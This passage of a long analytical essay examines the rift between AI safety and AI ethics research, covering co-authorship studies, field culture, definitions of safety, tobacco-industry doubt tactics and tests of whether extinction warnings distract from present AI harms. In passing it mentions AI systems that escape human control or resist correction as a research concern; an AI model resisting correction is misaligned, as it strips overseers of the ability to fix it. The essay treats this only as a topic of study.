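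Almost any criticism of another field could help the critic's own, so an analyst can easily see boundary-work everywhere. Tyndall's case suggests a stricter test, which is whether speakers describe their own field differently depending on the rival. An analyst could compare how safety researchers present their work to ethics scholars and to engineers who think extinction is science fiction. Stressing technical rigour to the first group and moral urgency to the second would resemble what Tyndall did. Ethics scholars might likewise stress social theory to computer scientists and measurable bias to grant committees. The analyst would need speeches and grant applications by the same people, and a second coder who didn't know what the first had concluded.

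Some of the hostility also has a simpler explanation. Bristow and colleagues think one root of the dispute is that safety researchers expect AI systems that people can't control, while ethics scholars consider this very unlikely for the foreseeable future. People who disagree about that would probably argue over money and government posts even if none of them cared about their own careers.

In a 2023 blog post, Emily Bender called talk of a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics ahistorical, because the word suggests that the two communities were once one. Bristow and colleagues' account of their origins supports her objection. AI ethics grew out of work on algorithmic bias, critical theory and STS, while today's safety community formed largely around preventing existential risk, and in many cases the two have had little to do with each other. An analyst could still classify Bender's objection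 as boundary-work, because if the communities were never one field, ethics scholars have less reason to treat safety researchers as estranged colleagues with an equal claim to be heard.

Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also denies that the term "artificial intelligence" refers to a coherent set of technologies. If that is right, it is hard to see how anyone could be an expert on the dangers of AI in general.

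### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the separation between AI safety and AI ethics research. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and drew up 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics. They kept papers that matched at least one keyword and used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both.

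They then scored each author based on that author's papers and mapped who had written with whom among the 4,564 people with at least two papers. Of these collaborations, 83.1% were between people in the same community.

The method probably inflates this figure. Two co-authors share at least one paper, which counts towards both of their scores, so they will tend to get the same label even if people choose co-authors without regard to field. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks where they had shuffled the authors' labels, but that doesn't remove the problem. They could have shuffled the papers' labels instead and recalculated the authors' scores.

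They also describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". But 51% of the authors in the network had a mixed record, so the communities overlap more than that description suggests.

The study also found that the two communities depend on a few well-connected people to link them. The 1% of authors with the most connections appeared on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between a safety author and an ethics author. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this dependence arises because a few researchers write with a great many others, rather than from the division between safety and ethics.

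Roytburg and Miller concluded that the links were extremely fragile because the share of chains running through the top 1% of authors fell to zero when they removed the 100 best-connected authors. But the top 1% of 4,564 authors is about 46 people, so removing 100 removed all of them and the share had to fall to zero. The share also fell to zero with shuffled labels.

More usefully, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. This suggests a real but moderate gap, although the labelling problem may affect this result too.

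The study left out journals and preprints, where some researchers may work across both fields, and this could make the gap look even wider. Keywords can also separate people who study the same thing. If "transparency" counts as an ethics word and "interpretability" as a safety word, two papers about how a model reaches its answers could be assigned to different fields. Researchers in most specialities work mainly with each other, so comparing safety and ethics with other pairs of neighbouring fields would show whether their separation is unusual.

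### How often papers confront the other side

Co-authorship can't show whether the two sides argue with each other. The latest version of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study, which covers 3,555 papers, looks at this directly. They had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and score how far it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. They used the scores to sort the papers into four groups:

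| Group | What the papers do | Share or number |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Say little or nothing about the other field's positions | 95.4% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Include both fields' concerns without dealing with their differences | 72 papers |
| Critical bridging | Discuss the differences and look for common ground | 59 papers |
| Radical confrontation | Reject the other field's way of framing the problem | 32 papers |

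The 95.4% figure is less dramatic than it looks because the scores don't measure whether an omission was deliberate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but a paper on making image recognition more reliable may omit AI ethics simply because the subject never came up in the work.

Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 came from the ethics side (1.48% of ethics papers) and 6 from the safety side (0.34% of safety papers). One of the 26 ethics papers argued that worries about losing control of AI assume abilities that real systems often lack.

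The fourfold difference may partly reflect where each community publishes its criticism, so it is not a reliable measure of how hostile each one is. The two conferences that supplied the ethics papers publish social criticism as well as technical work, while the safety papers were mostly technical. Safety researchers also argue on internet forums such as LessWrong, which the study left out.

The scores are also rather uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, including every paper that the model had first placed in one of the three rarer groups. Agreement was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining concerns, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. These figures rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the two read the model's reasons and changed some of their own judgements, so the higher figures are not a fully independent check.

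Even the papers that engaged with the other field rarely rejected the risks and remedies they discussed. Another model coded 1,254 stances that the 163 papers in the rarer groups took towards particular risks and remedies. The papers endorsed the risk or remedy in about 71% of cases and contested it in 1.4%. Boundary-work between the two communities is probably more common in open letters, interviews and social media posts than in research papers.

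### The culture of AI safety

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) examined web forums, career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions to study how the AI safety community sustains itself. They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

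They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a club, reads the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and takes a job building language models. In the evenings the student reads safety papers on the community's forums. The same community has influenced the student's beliefs, career and reading, and now also influences what companies and governments think about AI.

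Money helped too. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, gave grants to many of the community's organisations and projects. The fund closed that year when his exchange went bankrupt, but the community carried on.

According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), the study found that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming an intellectual monoculture. The paper proposes rules to make the community's claims easier for outsiders to check, such as requiring researchers to share their materials. This is a sensible response because it would help whether or not the community's beliefs are true.

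Ahmed and colleagues studied places where committed members gather, so they were likely to find a close-knit community and could easily miss safety researchers who never read the forums. They also chose not to study AI ethics in depth, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that little equivalent research on it exists. The study therefore can't show that safety researchers are more insular than ethics scholars, who also have their own conferences, friendships and favourite books.

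The sociologists Gil Eyal and Anna Thieser offer a different picture. Stanford PACS's *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series* (2025) announced a talk on their analysis of 168 job advertisements from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a 2026 conference paper from the same project, also covers safety experiments and collaboration networks. It describes AI safety as a "space between fields", where universities, companies, non-profits and governments exchange skills and money. In this account, people with mixed credentials hold the area together and benefit from its vagueness about what counts as expertise.

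Both accounts may be right, but about different people. Someone who learned about AI risk from a student club could now work beside a security engineer who took the job for the salary. But if the second account is right, "the AI safety community" is a poor guide to what everyone employed in AI safety believes.

Many safety researchers also built their own institutions outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that this freed them from academia's burdens but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths. In Gieryn's terms, they gained autonomy, because they could study loss of control without first persuading a university department that the subject was respectable. They also had fewer colleagues whose job was to disagree with them.

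### Who gets to define AI safety?

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that much of what people call AI ethics belongs to AI safety. They propose that a research project counts as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI. This definition covers biased algorithms, privacy breaches and misinformation as well as AI that escapes human control.

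Harding and Kirk-Giannini show that many safety researchers and organisations already define the field in roughly this broad way, but in practice people in the field often treat bias and privacy as marginal and reserve "safety" for future catastrophes. They are recommending a definition, and they judge it by its usefulness. They point out that a field's boundaries affect what its researchers read, who collaborates with whom and which experts politicians invite. If officials adopted the broad definition, they could no longer leave ethics scholars off a safety panel on the grounds that their work belongs to a different field.

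Not everyone would gain from the change. A funder who cares only about loss of control would still need a narrower term for it. Some ethics scholars might refuse the label, because accepting it would mean competing for grants and posts in a field whose best-known institutions belong to other people.

Governments already use the word "safety" in both senses. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls AI safety a "boundary object", something that different groups can use together without agreeing on exactly what it means. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* treated discrimination as a safety problem, while California's vetoed bill SB 1047 was mainly about mass casualties and enormous financial losses. An AI model could be safe by one standard and unsafe by the other. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered civil rights, jobs and biological weapons under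 the same heading, which helped groups with different priorities to support it.

People can contest a boundary by redefining a word. At the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, Vice President Kamala Harris described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs, and asked whether that was not "existential for her". Wang reads this as a challenge to the summit's focus on existential risk and as a way of asking whose safety matters. Harris's wording effectively claimed attention for present victims, but someone who agrees that the woman's situation is terrible may still want a separate word for human extinction.

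Harding and Kirk-Giannini want people to judge every effort to reduce AI's harms on its merits, not by the community it comes from. That would be fairer, but a funder would still face a difficult choice between, say, a study of biased hiring software and a study of AI models that resist correction. To compare them, the funder needs some estimate of how likely people are to lose control of AI.

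## Manufactured doubt and the comparison with tobacco

A funder may have no good estimate of how likely people are to lose control of AI because nobody knows how to make one, because researchers have been busy with other questions, or because someone has hidden the evidence. Agnotology is the study of how people produce ignorance and doubt, sometimes on purpose. Its best-known case is the tobacco industry, which spent decades telling smokers that nobody had proved cigarettes caused cancer. Some critics of AI warnings think AI firms have done the reverse, by encouraging people to believe that AI is dangerous. Others expect the firms to copy the tobacco industry more directly, by encouraging doubt that it is.

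### Three kinds of ignorance

Proctor and Schiebinger's *Agnotology* (2008) opens with a chapter in which the historian Robert Proctor distinguishes three kinds of ignorance:

- A starting state: nobody has found out yet. Scientists know nothing about time before the Big Bang, for example.
- A result of selective attention: people looked elsewhere. European colonisers brought home quinine for malaria but ignored the plants that people in the colonies used to end pregnancies, because European governments wanted larger populations. Perhaps nobody ever decided to suppress this knowledge.
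- A deliberate product: someone works to keep other people from knowing, as companies do with trade secrets and armies do with classified research.

All three kinds of ignorance could occur in AI. Nobody yet knows how a system far more capable than people would behave. Some of AI's harms may go unstudied because funders prefer other topics. A company might also bury a worrying test result. Proctor doesn't think all ignorance is bad, though, and a company might have good reasons to keep a dangerous method secret.

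Proctor warns that the idea of deliberate ignorance "easily lends itself to paranoia". A critic who accuses an AI company of manufacturing ignorance therefore has to show that the gap in knowledge did not arise in a more innocent way.

### How the tobacco strategy worked

By 1953 several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. That December, Ernst Wynder and his colleagues reported that 58% of the mice they had painted with cigarette tar had developed cancerous tumours. The industry's response went roughly like this:

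1. **The companies joined forces.** In mid-December the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and turned to the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. PBS's *A Council of War* quotes two of the firm's memos. One recorded that the executives wanted a campaign "entirely 'pro cigarette' in nature", and the other called the link with cancer "a serious problem of public relations".
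2. **They promised research.** In January 1954 they ran a full-page advertisement, the "Frank Statement", in 448 newspapers. It said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and announced a Tobacco Industry Research Committee to look into the question.
3. **They paid for research that avoided the question.** The committee eventually spent hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly on basic biochemistry that could not show whether cigarettes were dangerous. Its executive director came from Hill & Knowlton and had no scientific background.
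4. **They suggested other causes.** A newsletter that went to hundreds of thousands of doctors blamed viruses, air pollution and mites in the feathers of pet birds. One of its headlines was "Lung Cancer Rare in Bald Men".
5. **They kept the question open.** Whatever the evidence, the industry asked for more. In court it later argued both that everyone had always known smoking was dangerous and that nobody had proved it.

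In a 1966 poll, fewer than half of American adults called smoking a "major" cause of lung cancer. The poll can't show how far the industry was responsible for this, since smokers had their own reasons to hope that cigarettes were safe. The industry's influence on a later government risk assessment of secondhand smoke is easier to trace. Landman and Glantz (2009) describe how tactics that Philip Morris designed and called "sand in the gears" delayed the assessment by two and a half years, until December 1992.

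The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway named this approach the "Tobacco Strategy" in their 2010 book *Merchants of Doubt*. In a passage quoted in LitCharts' *Merchants of Doubt*, they write that the strategy needed scientists because it attacked science. They found it again in disputes over asbestos, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. NYU's *Merchants of Doubt*, a review of the book, explains that some participants were motivated by a belief that regulation would help bring about socialism. An analyst who looked only for payments would have missed these people.

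### The documents that proved intent

To prove deliberate deception, an analyst has to show what the speakers believed, that they told the public something different, and that they meant to mislead. The tobacco companies' own documents supplied evidence of all three.

The historian Allan Brandt went through many of the tobacco industry's internal documents in the US Department of Justice's *United States’ Written Direct Examination of Allan M. Brandt, Ph.D*. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a scientist at the tobacco company RJ Reynolds, reviewed the research and wrote that clinical data tended to confirm the relationship between heavy smoking and lung cancer. Three years later his colleague Alan Rodgman reported isolating several cancer-causing chemicals from the smoke of Camel cigarettes. In public, the industry kept saying there was no proof.

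These papers show what the company's scientists knew, but they don't prove that executives meant to deceive anyone. Other documents are more direct evidence of intent. Timothy Hartnett, the president of Brown & Williamson, wrote in December 1953 that the industry needed astute selling "to get the industry out of this hole". He also worried about how to handle "significantly negative research results". In 1954 he became the first chairman of the research committee. A 1969 Brown & Williamson memo contains the words "Doubt is our product". In 1971 Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, described the goal as creating "doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

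The case is strong because so many documents, from different companies and decades, fit together, even though Hartnett might have hoped in 1953 that honest research would clear cigarettes and Teague's review was cautious. After a nine-month trial, Kessler (2006) ruled in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* that the companies had carried out a scheme to defraud consumers in most of the areas the government alleged. The ruling contained more than 4,000 findings of fact. The US District Court for the District of Columbia later called the evidence "overwhelming" in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2016).

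Brandt and Proctor have both testified against the tobacco industry, so they have a stake in this history too. But anyone can check their account against the documents they quote.

### Have AI firms reversed the strategy?

AlgorithmWatch is a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, its head of journalism, Kayser-Bril (2026), argues that AI firms do the opposite of what cigarette makers did. Cigarette makers denied a present danger and asked for more research, whereas AI executives play up a future one. This makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the people who build AI can control it. Kayser-Bril adds that technology firms still use the cigarette makers' method elsewhere. At a March 2026 trial, experts from Meta and YouTube argued that there was too little evidence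 to blame the companies' products for addiction.

Kayser-Bril concedes that the executives probably didn't plan this in a secret meeting, and more likely "saw the power of the 'existential risk' narrative and pushed ahead". That is sensible, but the tobacco case was so damning because the companies publicly denied evidence that their own scientists took seriously. An executive who repeats a warning because it is useful may also believe it.

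The rest of the argument is uneven. Kayser-Bril points out that Elon Musk and other executives signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, but none of them paused. That is a fair reason to doubt Musk, who set up xAI the same month. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the letter. It also asked all laboratories to stop together, so someone could sincerely support it and still refuse to stop alone.

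Kayser-Bril also claims that older government documents, such as American ones from 2016, never listed societal collapse among AI's risks. But the best-known American document of that year, the White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the fear that superintelligent machines could escape human control and leave humanity extinct, and notes that some industry leaders had recently voiced it. The report concludes that such concerns should have little effect on current policy, and that the best preparation is to deal with risks people can already see. Governments had therefore encountered the extinction claim before 2023, but Kayser-Bril is right that they had given it much less weight.

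Kayser-Bril also says that Ursula von der Leyen pushed to water down the EU's AI Act a few months after repeating the extinction warning in a September 2023 speech. The European Commission made its main proposal to loosen the Act in November 2025, more than two years after the speech. It cited the burden on business and the lack of finished technical standards, not extinction.

Finally, to show how unusual the AI firms' strategy is, Kayser-Bril observes that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. This could equally be evidence that some AI executives are worried, because companies in other dangerous industries evidently didn't think frightening people was good for business.

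### Scepticism as a political tool

In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, considered whether AI firms might encourage doubt about superintelligence to avoid regulation. Baum distinguished scepticism that aims to understand the subject better from "politicized" scepticism, which people express for another purpose. The same person can have both aims.

Baum thought such a campaign could work even better than the tobacco industry's had. Outside researchers studied the harm from cigarettes, but many of the people who understand AI best build it for a living. Baum compared this to leaving cancer research to the agronomists who grow tobacco. Many computer scientists already doubted that superintelligence was possible, partly because the field had lost funding over failed promises before, so a firm could quote honest sceptics without paying them. The doubt is also hard to remove, because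 nobody can test a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. Companies such as Facebook and Google also have great influence over what people read.

Baum found only hints of this in 2018. Sceptics were not running advertising campaigns, and of 45 projects to build artificial general intelligence, only two dismissed concerns about its risks. Baum did not take a side on whether the sceptics were right, and noted that firms might instead express concern about superintelligence to look responsible. Because the paper allows for both kinds of behaviour, it is a useful guide to what might happen, but neither would make it a successful prediction.

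There is more evidence now, though most of it concerns politics rather than science. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, has funded campaigns against state AI rules. In 2023 the firm also told a House of Lords inquiry that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem, that people can't see how an AI model reaches its answers. Researchers had not resolved it and still haven't. This false reassurance to legislators from an investor in AI is close to what Baum feared. Calling it deliberate deception would require evidence that the firm knew it was false.

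A company paying a sceptic's salary is weaker evidence of manufactured doubt. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who has called the fear of extinction preposterous, was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025. He might well have said the same at a university, just as Evan Hubinger might have worried about extinction without a job at Anthropic.

Undisclosed payments would be stronger evidence. Proctor describes how Philip Morris paid historians from 1987 through a programme called Project Cosmic, and how one of them published an article on the early history of the tobacco controversy without disclosing the payments. An investigator could look for similar arrangements among academics on either side of the AI debate.

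### The three cases compared

| | Tobacco | Extinction warnings | Denial of AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known privately | Company scientists took the cancer evidence seriously by 1953 and had found carcinogens in smoke by 1956 | Emails show that some of OpenAI's founders feared AI in private too | Unclear, since most of the evidence consists of public statements |
| Said publicly | Nobody has proved that smoking causes cancer | AI could cause human extinction | The danger is imaginary, remote or already under control |
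| Who paid | Cigarette companies, through their research committee and lobbying body | AI firms employ some of the people who warn, and philanthropists fund others | Investors and firms fund some opponents of regulation, but many sceptics receive nothing from them |
| Documents | Tens of millions, which a 1998 legal settlement forced online | Emails from lawsuits, blog posts and open letters | Signed essays and submissions to legislators |
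| Policy delayed | The assessment of secondhand smoke, among others | Parts of the EU's AI Act, if Kayser-Bril is right | Possibly SB 1047, although its opponents also raised costs and innovation |

The tobacco column is based on court findings, and the other two on a much thinner public record. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* dates the first research using internal tobacco documents to 1995, more than forty years after the Plaza Hotel meeting. The public record for the other two columns may also grow if lawsuits uncover, for example, an email in which an AI executive calls extinction a useful story, or one in which an executive who mocks the idea admits to being afraid.

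The last row also depends on showing that a statement changed what legislators did. Researchers can measure whether extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms without determining anyone's motives.

### Intent and harm

Scientists settled whether smoking causes lung cancer decades before the public saw most of the tobacco companies' documents, so exposing the companies' motives was not what settled the question. In September 1953 the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine* wrote that the association between smoking and lung cancer amounted to "proof within the everyday meaning of the word". In the following years, E. Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn followed more than 200,000 men and found that lung cancer killed smokers at 24 times the rate of non-smokers. Oscar Auerbach's team examined lung tissue from autopsies under the microscope without knowing which patients had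 smoked, and its findings were also consistent with cigarettes causing cancer. Brandt thinks scientists largely agreed by the end of the 1950s, while Kessler's ruling dates the consensus to the US Surgeon General's report of 1964.

Kessler also treated harm and deception as separate matters in her ruling. She first found that smoking causes disease, then examined what the companies had known and said about it. She needed the first finding because the companies could not have falsely denied a danger that didn't exist.

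The documents still helped to establish who was legally responsible, and they gave people good reason to distrust research the industry had paid for. A few also contained evidence about the danger itself. Rodgman's chemical analysis showed that cigarette smoke contained carcinogens, regardless of who had paid for the research, and outside researchers later confirmed one of his main results. In the same way, an AI company's unpublished safety tests, unlike a memo about its marketing, could be evidence about the risk of extinction.

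The committee behind the 1964 report considered two studies by the American Tobacco Company, which had found no extra deaths among its heavy-smoking workforce. According to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, the committee rejected them for "major defects". The studies would have been flawed whoever had paid for them, because they compared the workers with the general population, which includes people too ill to work, and did not record which workers smoked.

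## Testing whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to the risk of human extinction from AI reduces attention to AI's present harms. *Nature*'s 2023 editorial relied on a version of it, and many other critics have repeated it.

"Attention" can mean several things, though, and evidence about one may be of little use for judging another. Voters could stay just as worried about biased hiring software while legislators forgot about it.

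| Where the distraction might happen | What would support the hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Public concern | People who hear extinction warnings worry less about present harms than similar people who don't |
| Media coverage | After a wave of warnings, editors publish less about present harms than they otherwise would have |
| Funding | Foundations or governments move money away from present harms instead of finding new money for extinction |
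| Legislation | Lawmakers drop, delay or weaken rules on present harms because extinction has taken their time or become their priority |

Each test needs a comparison with what would have happened without the warnings, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles on AI one year, 40 of them about present harms. The next year it publishes 300, of which 90 are about present harms and most of the rest are about extinction. The share on present harms has fallen from 40% to 30%, but their number has more than doubled. A critic of the warnings could cite the smaller share and a defender the larger number, but neither figure shows what the paper would have published if nobody had mentioned extinction.

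### Three experiments with news headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best evidence on public concern. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

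One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about immediate risks, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in topic.

Participants then rated AI's catastrophic risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, the researchers asked about *capability* (whether AI would cause or be capable of causing the outcome). They then realised that this question might mix likelihood with impact, so in Study 2 they asked separately about *likelihood* (whether the outcome would happen within ten years) and *impact* (how significant it would be if it happened). In Study 3 they asked about all three.

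The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines on average ratings. Asterisks mark results that stayed statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing multiple hypotheses.

| Rating | First test | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause catastrophe (1–5 scale) | +0.28* (Study 1) | +0.25* |
| Capability to cause immediate harms (1–5 scale) | +0.18* (Study 1) | +0.12 |
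| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10 scale) | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10 scale) | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, although the evidence for this was weaker when Study 3 used a ten-point scale. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in Study 1 they raised it slightly. Participants in Study 3 considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

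The awkward result is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought that bias, misinformation and similar harms would matter less if they happened. The distraction hypothesis predicts roughly this, since other harms look minor next to the end of humanity. The adjusted P value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05 but too close to it to dismiss the result. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and at that threshold three or four would pass by luck even if the headlines had no effect.

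Study 3 is the better guide because it was larger and had participants rate every statement instead of one from each category. The estimated rise was 0.11, which was not significant. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the plausible range between a fall of about 0.2 and a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 looks unlikely, at least among Americans. Study 3 had no British participants, and the fall might have been larger in Britain. Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so other researchers could check this.

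The article's title is therefore a little too strong. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

The ratings also don't require people to prioritise. Someone can give both extinction and bias nine out of ten, but a government can't spend the same money on both. An experiment that gave participants 100 points to divide between the two would test the trade-off more directly.

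Even that would be weak evidence about lawmakers or budgets. The participants read a few headlines once, but a minister may hear from the same advisers and lobbyists for years. A minister can also introduce only a limited number of bills, and may drop one on hiring software while remaining just as worried about the software. Many participants, including those in the control group, would already have heard extinction warnings by February 2024. The experiments measured the effect of five more headlines, so they could have missed a distraction that began in spring 2023 and affected every group equally.

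Other research suggests that extinction warnings draw less public attention than critics fear. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to see which might move them to act. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers also found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after the extinction warnings of 2023 and rose only in August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. These results presumably disappointed the researchers, who want the public to demand action on AI risks, including extinction. But a message that fails to mobilise the public could still take up the attention of journalists and officials.

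### The argument, premise by premise

Because critics usually state the distraction argument in a sentence or two, Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed it from newspaper articles, interviews and blog posts. One of the seven researchers, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. Their version goes like this:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects: it increases hype and investment; it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation; it lets companies frame public debate around future risks; and it leads politicians to focus their bills on future AI.
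2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
3. So it distracts from addressing those harms.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but Swoboda and colleagues judge the premises "largely unsupported". For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

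They point out that tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy discussions, usually by playing risks down. AI executives could therefore be prominent because of their money and existing power, even without any talk of extinction.

On framing, they note that Google's chief executive publicly called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model unacceptable, and that the company took the feature offline. In 2024, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted everyone to talk about future dangers would have less reason to silence its staff. But neither example is much evidence of what the companies say to legislators, and a company might want to control the details while encouraging general talk of future dangers.

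They also doubt that the effects in the first premise would lead to distraction, because attention and money are not always zero-sum. Someone who hears about extinction may also become interested in AI's other dangers. But they accept that some trade-offs exist. A regulator worried about bias might make companies clean their training data, which might do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

This is a fair assessment of how little evidence critics have offered, but it is weaker as evidence that no distraction occurred. Most of the examples show that people still gave attention to present harms, while the hypothesis is that they would have given more without the extinction warnings.

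### An early check on attention and money

Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on an analysis that Erich Grunewald published in late 2023. Grunewald worked in AI governance and was closer to the people who fear extinction than to their critics, but had noticed that both sides were making confident claims without looking at any data. The analysis covers five kinds of evidence:

- **Policy.** President Biden's 2023 executive order covered present harms as well as catastrophic risks. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November fits the distraction hypothesis better, because three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction.
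- **Searches.** Google searches for most present harms, and for the people and organisations working on them, held steady or rose after the warnings of spring 2023.
- **Followers.** Prominent AI ethics advocates gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before.
- **Funding.** The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. Its previous grant had been $570,000 over five years. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.
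- **Environmentalism.** People seldom complain that climate change distracts from air pollution or the loss of habitats. Grunewald thought this comparison proved little, because almost everyone who worries about the present effects of climate change also worries about its future ones.

Grunewald also used a model to try to separate the effect of interest in extinction from that of interest in AI generally. More searches about extinction were associated with slightly fewer for "AI ethics", fewer for copyright and more for the Algorithmic Justice League. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Grunewald admitted that it was unrealistic to assume, as the model does, that nothing else affected both kinds of search. Most searches about copyright also have nothing to do with AI.

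None of this measures media coverage. Searches and followers reflect what the public looks for. Testing the effect on coverage would require counting articles and estimating how many would have appeared without the warnings. The grants are better evidence on funding, and they make a sudden collapse very unlikely. However, foundations can take a year or more to change what they fund, and a list of successful grants leaves out the applicants they rejected.

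Government budgets may be a better place to look for a trade-off. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This set aside some present harms in favour of risks the government considered more serious. But the government stressed weapons, cyberattacks and crime when it announced the change, so national security explains the decision at least as well as fear of extinction does.

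It is also hard to separate spending on extinction risks from spending on present harms. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over several rounds, with each expert seeing the others' reasons between rounds. The five risks the experts expected to do the most severe harm within five years were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information. A grant to study cyberattacks or false information could count towards either category.

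### Why the EU delayed its AI Act

The most important test of the legislative version is the EU's AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for loans, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and gave high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, another year, until August 2028.

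A supporter of the distraction hypothesis could point to the rules that the EU did not delay. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a note by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the amendment did not defer the duties on general-purpose models. Those duties include the rules on systemic risks from the most capable models, the part of the Act closest to fears about losing control of AI. Job applicants therefore have to wait for protection while the systemic-risk rules remain in force, as one would expect if concern about extinction had made present harms a lower priority.

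But the two sets of rules were at different stages. The duties on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and companies could follow a code of practice. The high-risk rules depended on technical standards that didn't exist yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard came out only in October 2026.

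The amendment attributes the delay to late standards, the late appointment of national authorities and the resulting costs. None of its 47 introductory recitals mentions extinction. Official explanations can leave out the real reasons, so comparing this one with what companies asked for is useful.

In July 2025, the heads of 46 companies, including Airbus, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI firm Mistral, called for a two-year pause on EU AI rules. The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) quotes their complaint that the rules put "Europe's AI ambitions at risk". The Trump administration was also attacking the EU's AI Act as excessive. Airlines and carmakers gain little from talk of extinction, but they use AI and would have to comply with the rules.

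Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the Commission's proposals with the industry's requests. The trade association DigitalEurope had asked that the high-risk rules apply no sooner than 12 months after the standards were ready. Meta, whose leaders did not sign the extinction statement, wanted the EU to pause the whole Act so that Europe would not fall behind in the "global AI race". The digital industry's annual spending on lobbying in Brussels had grown from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million.

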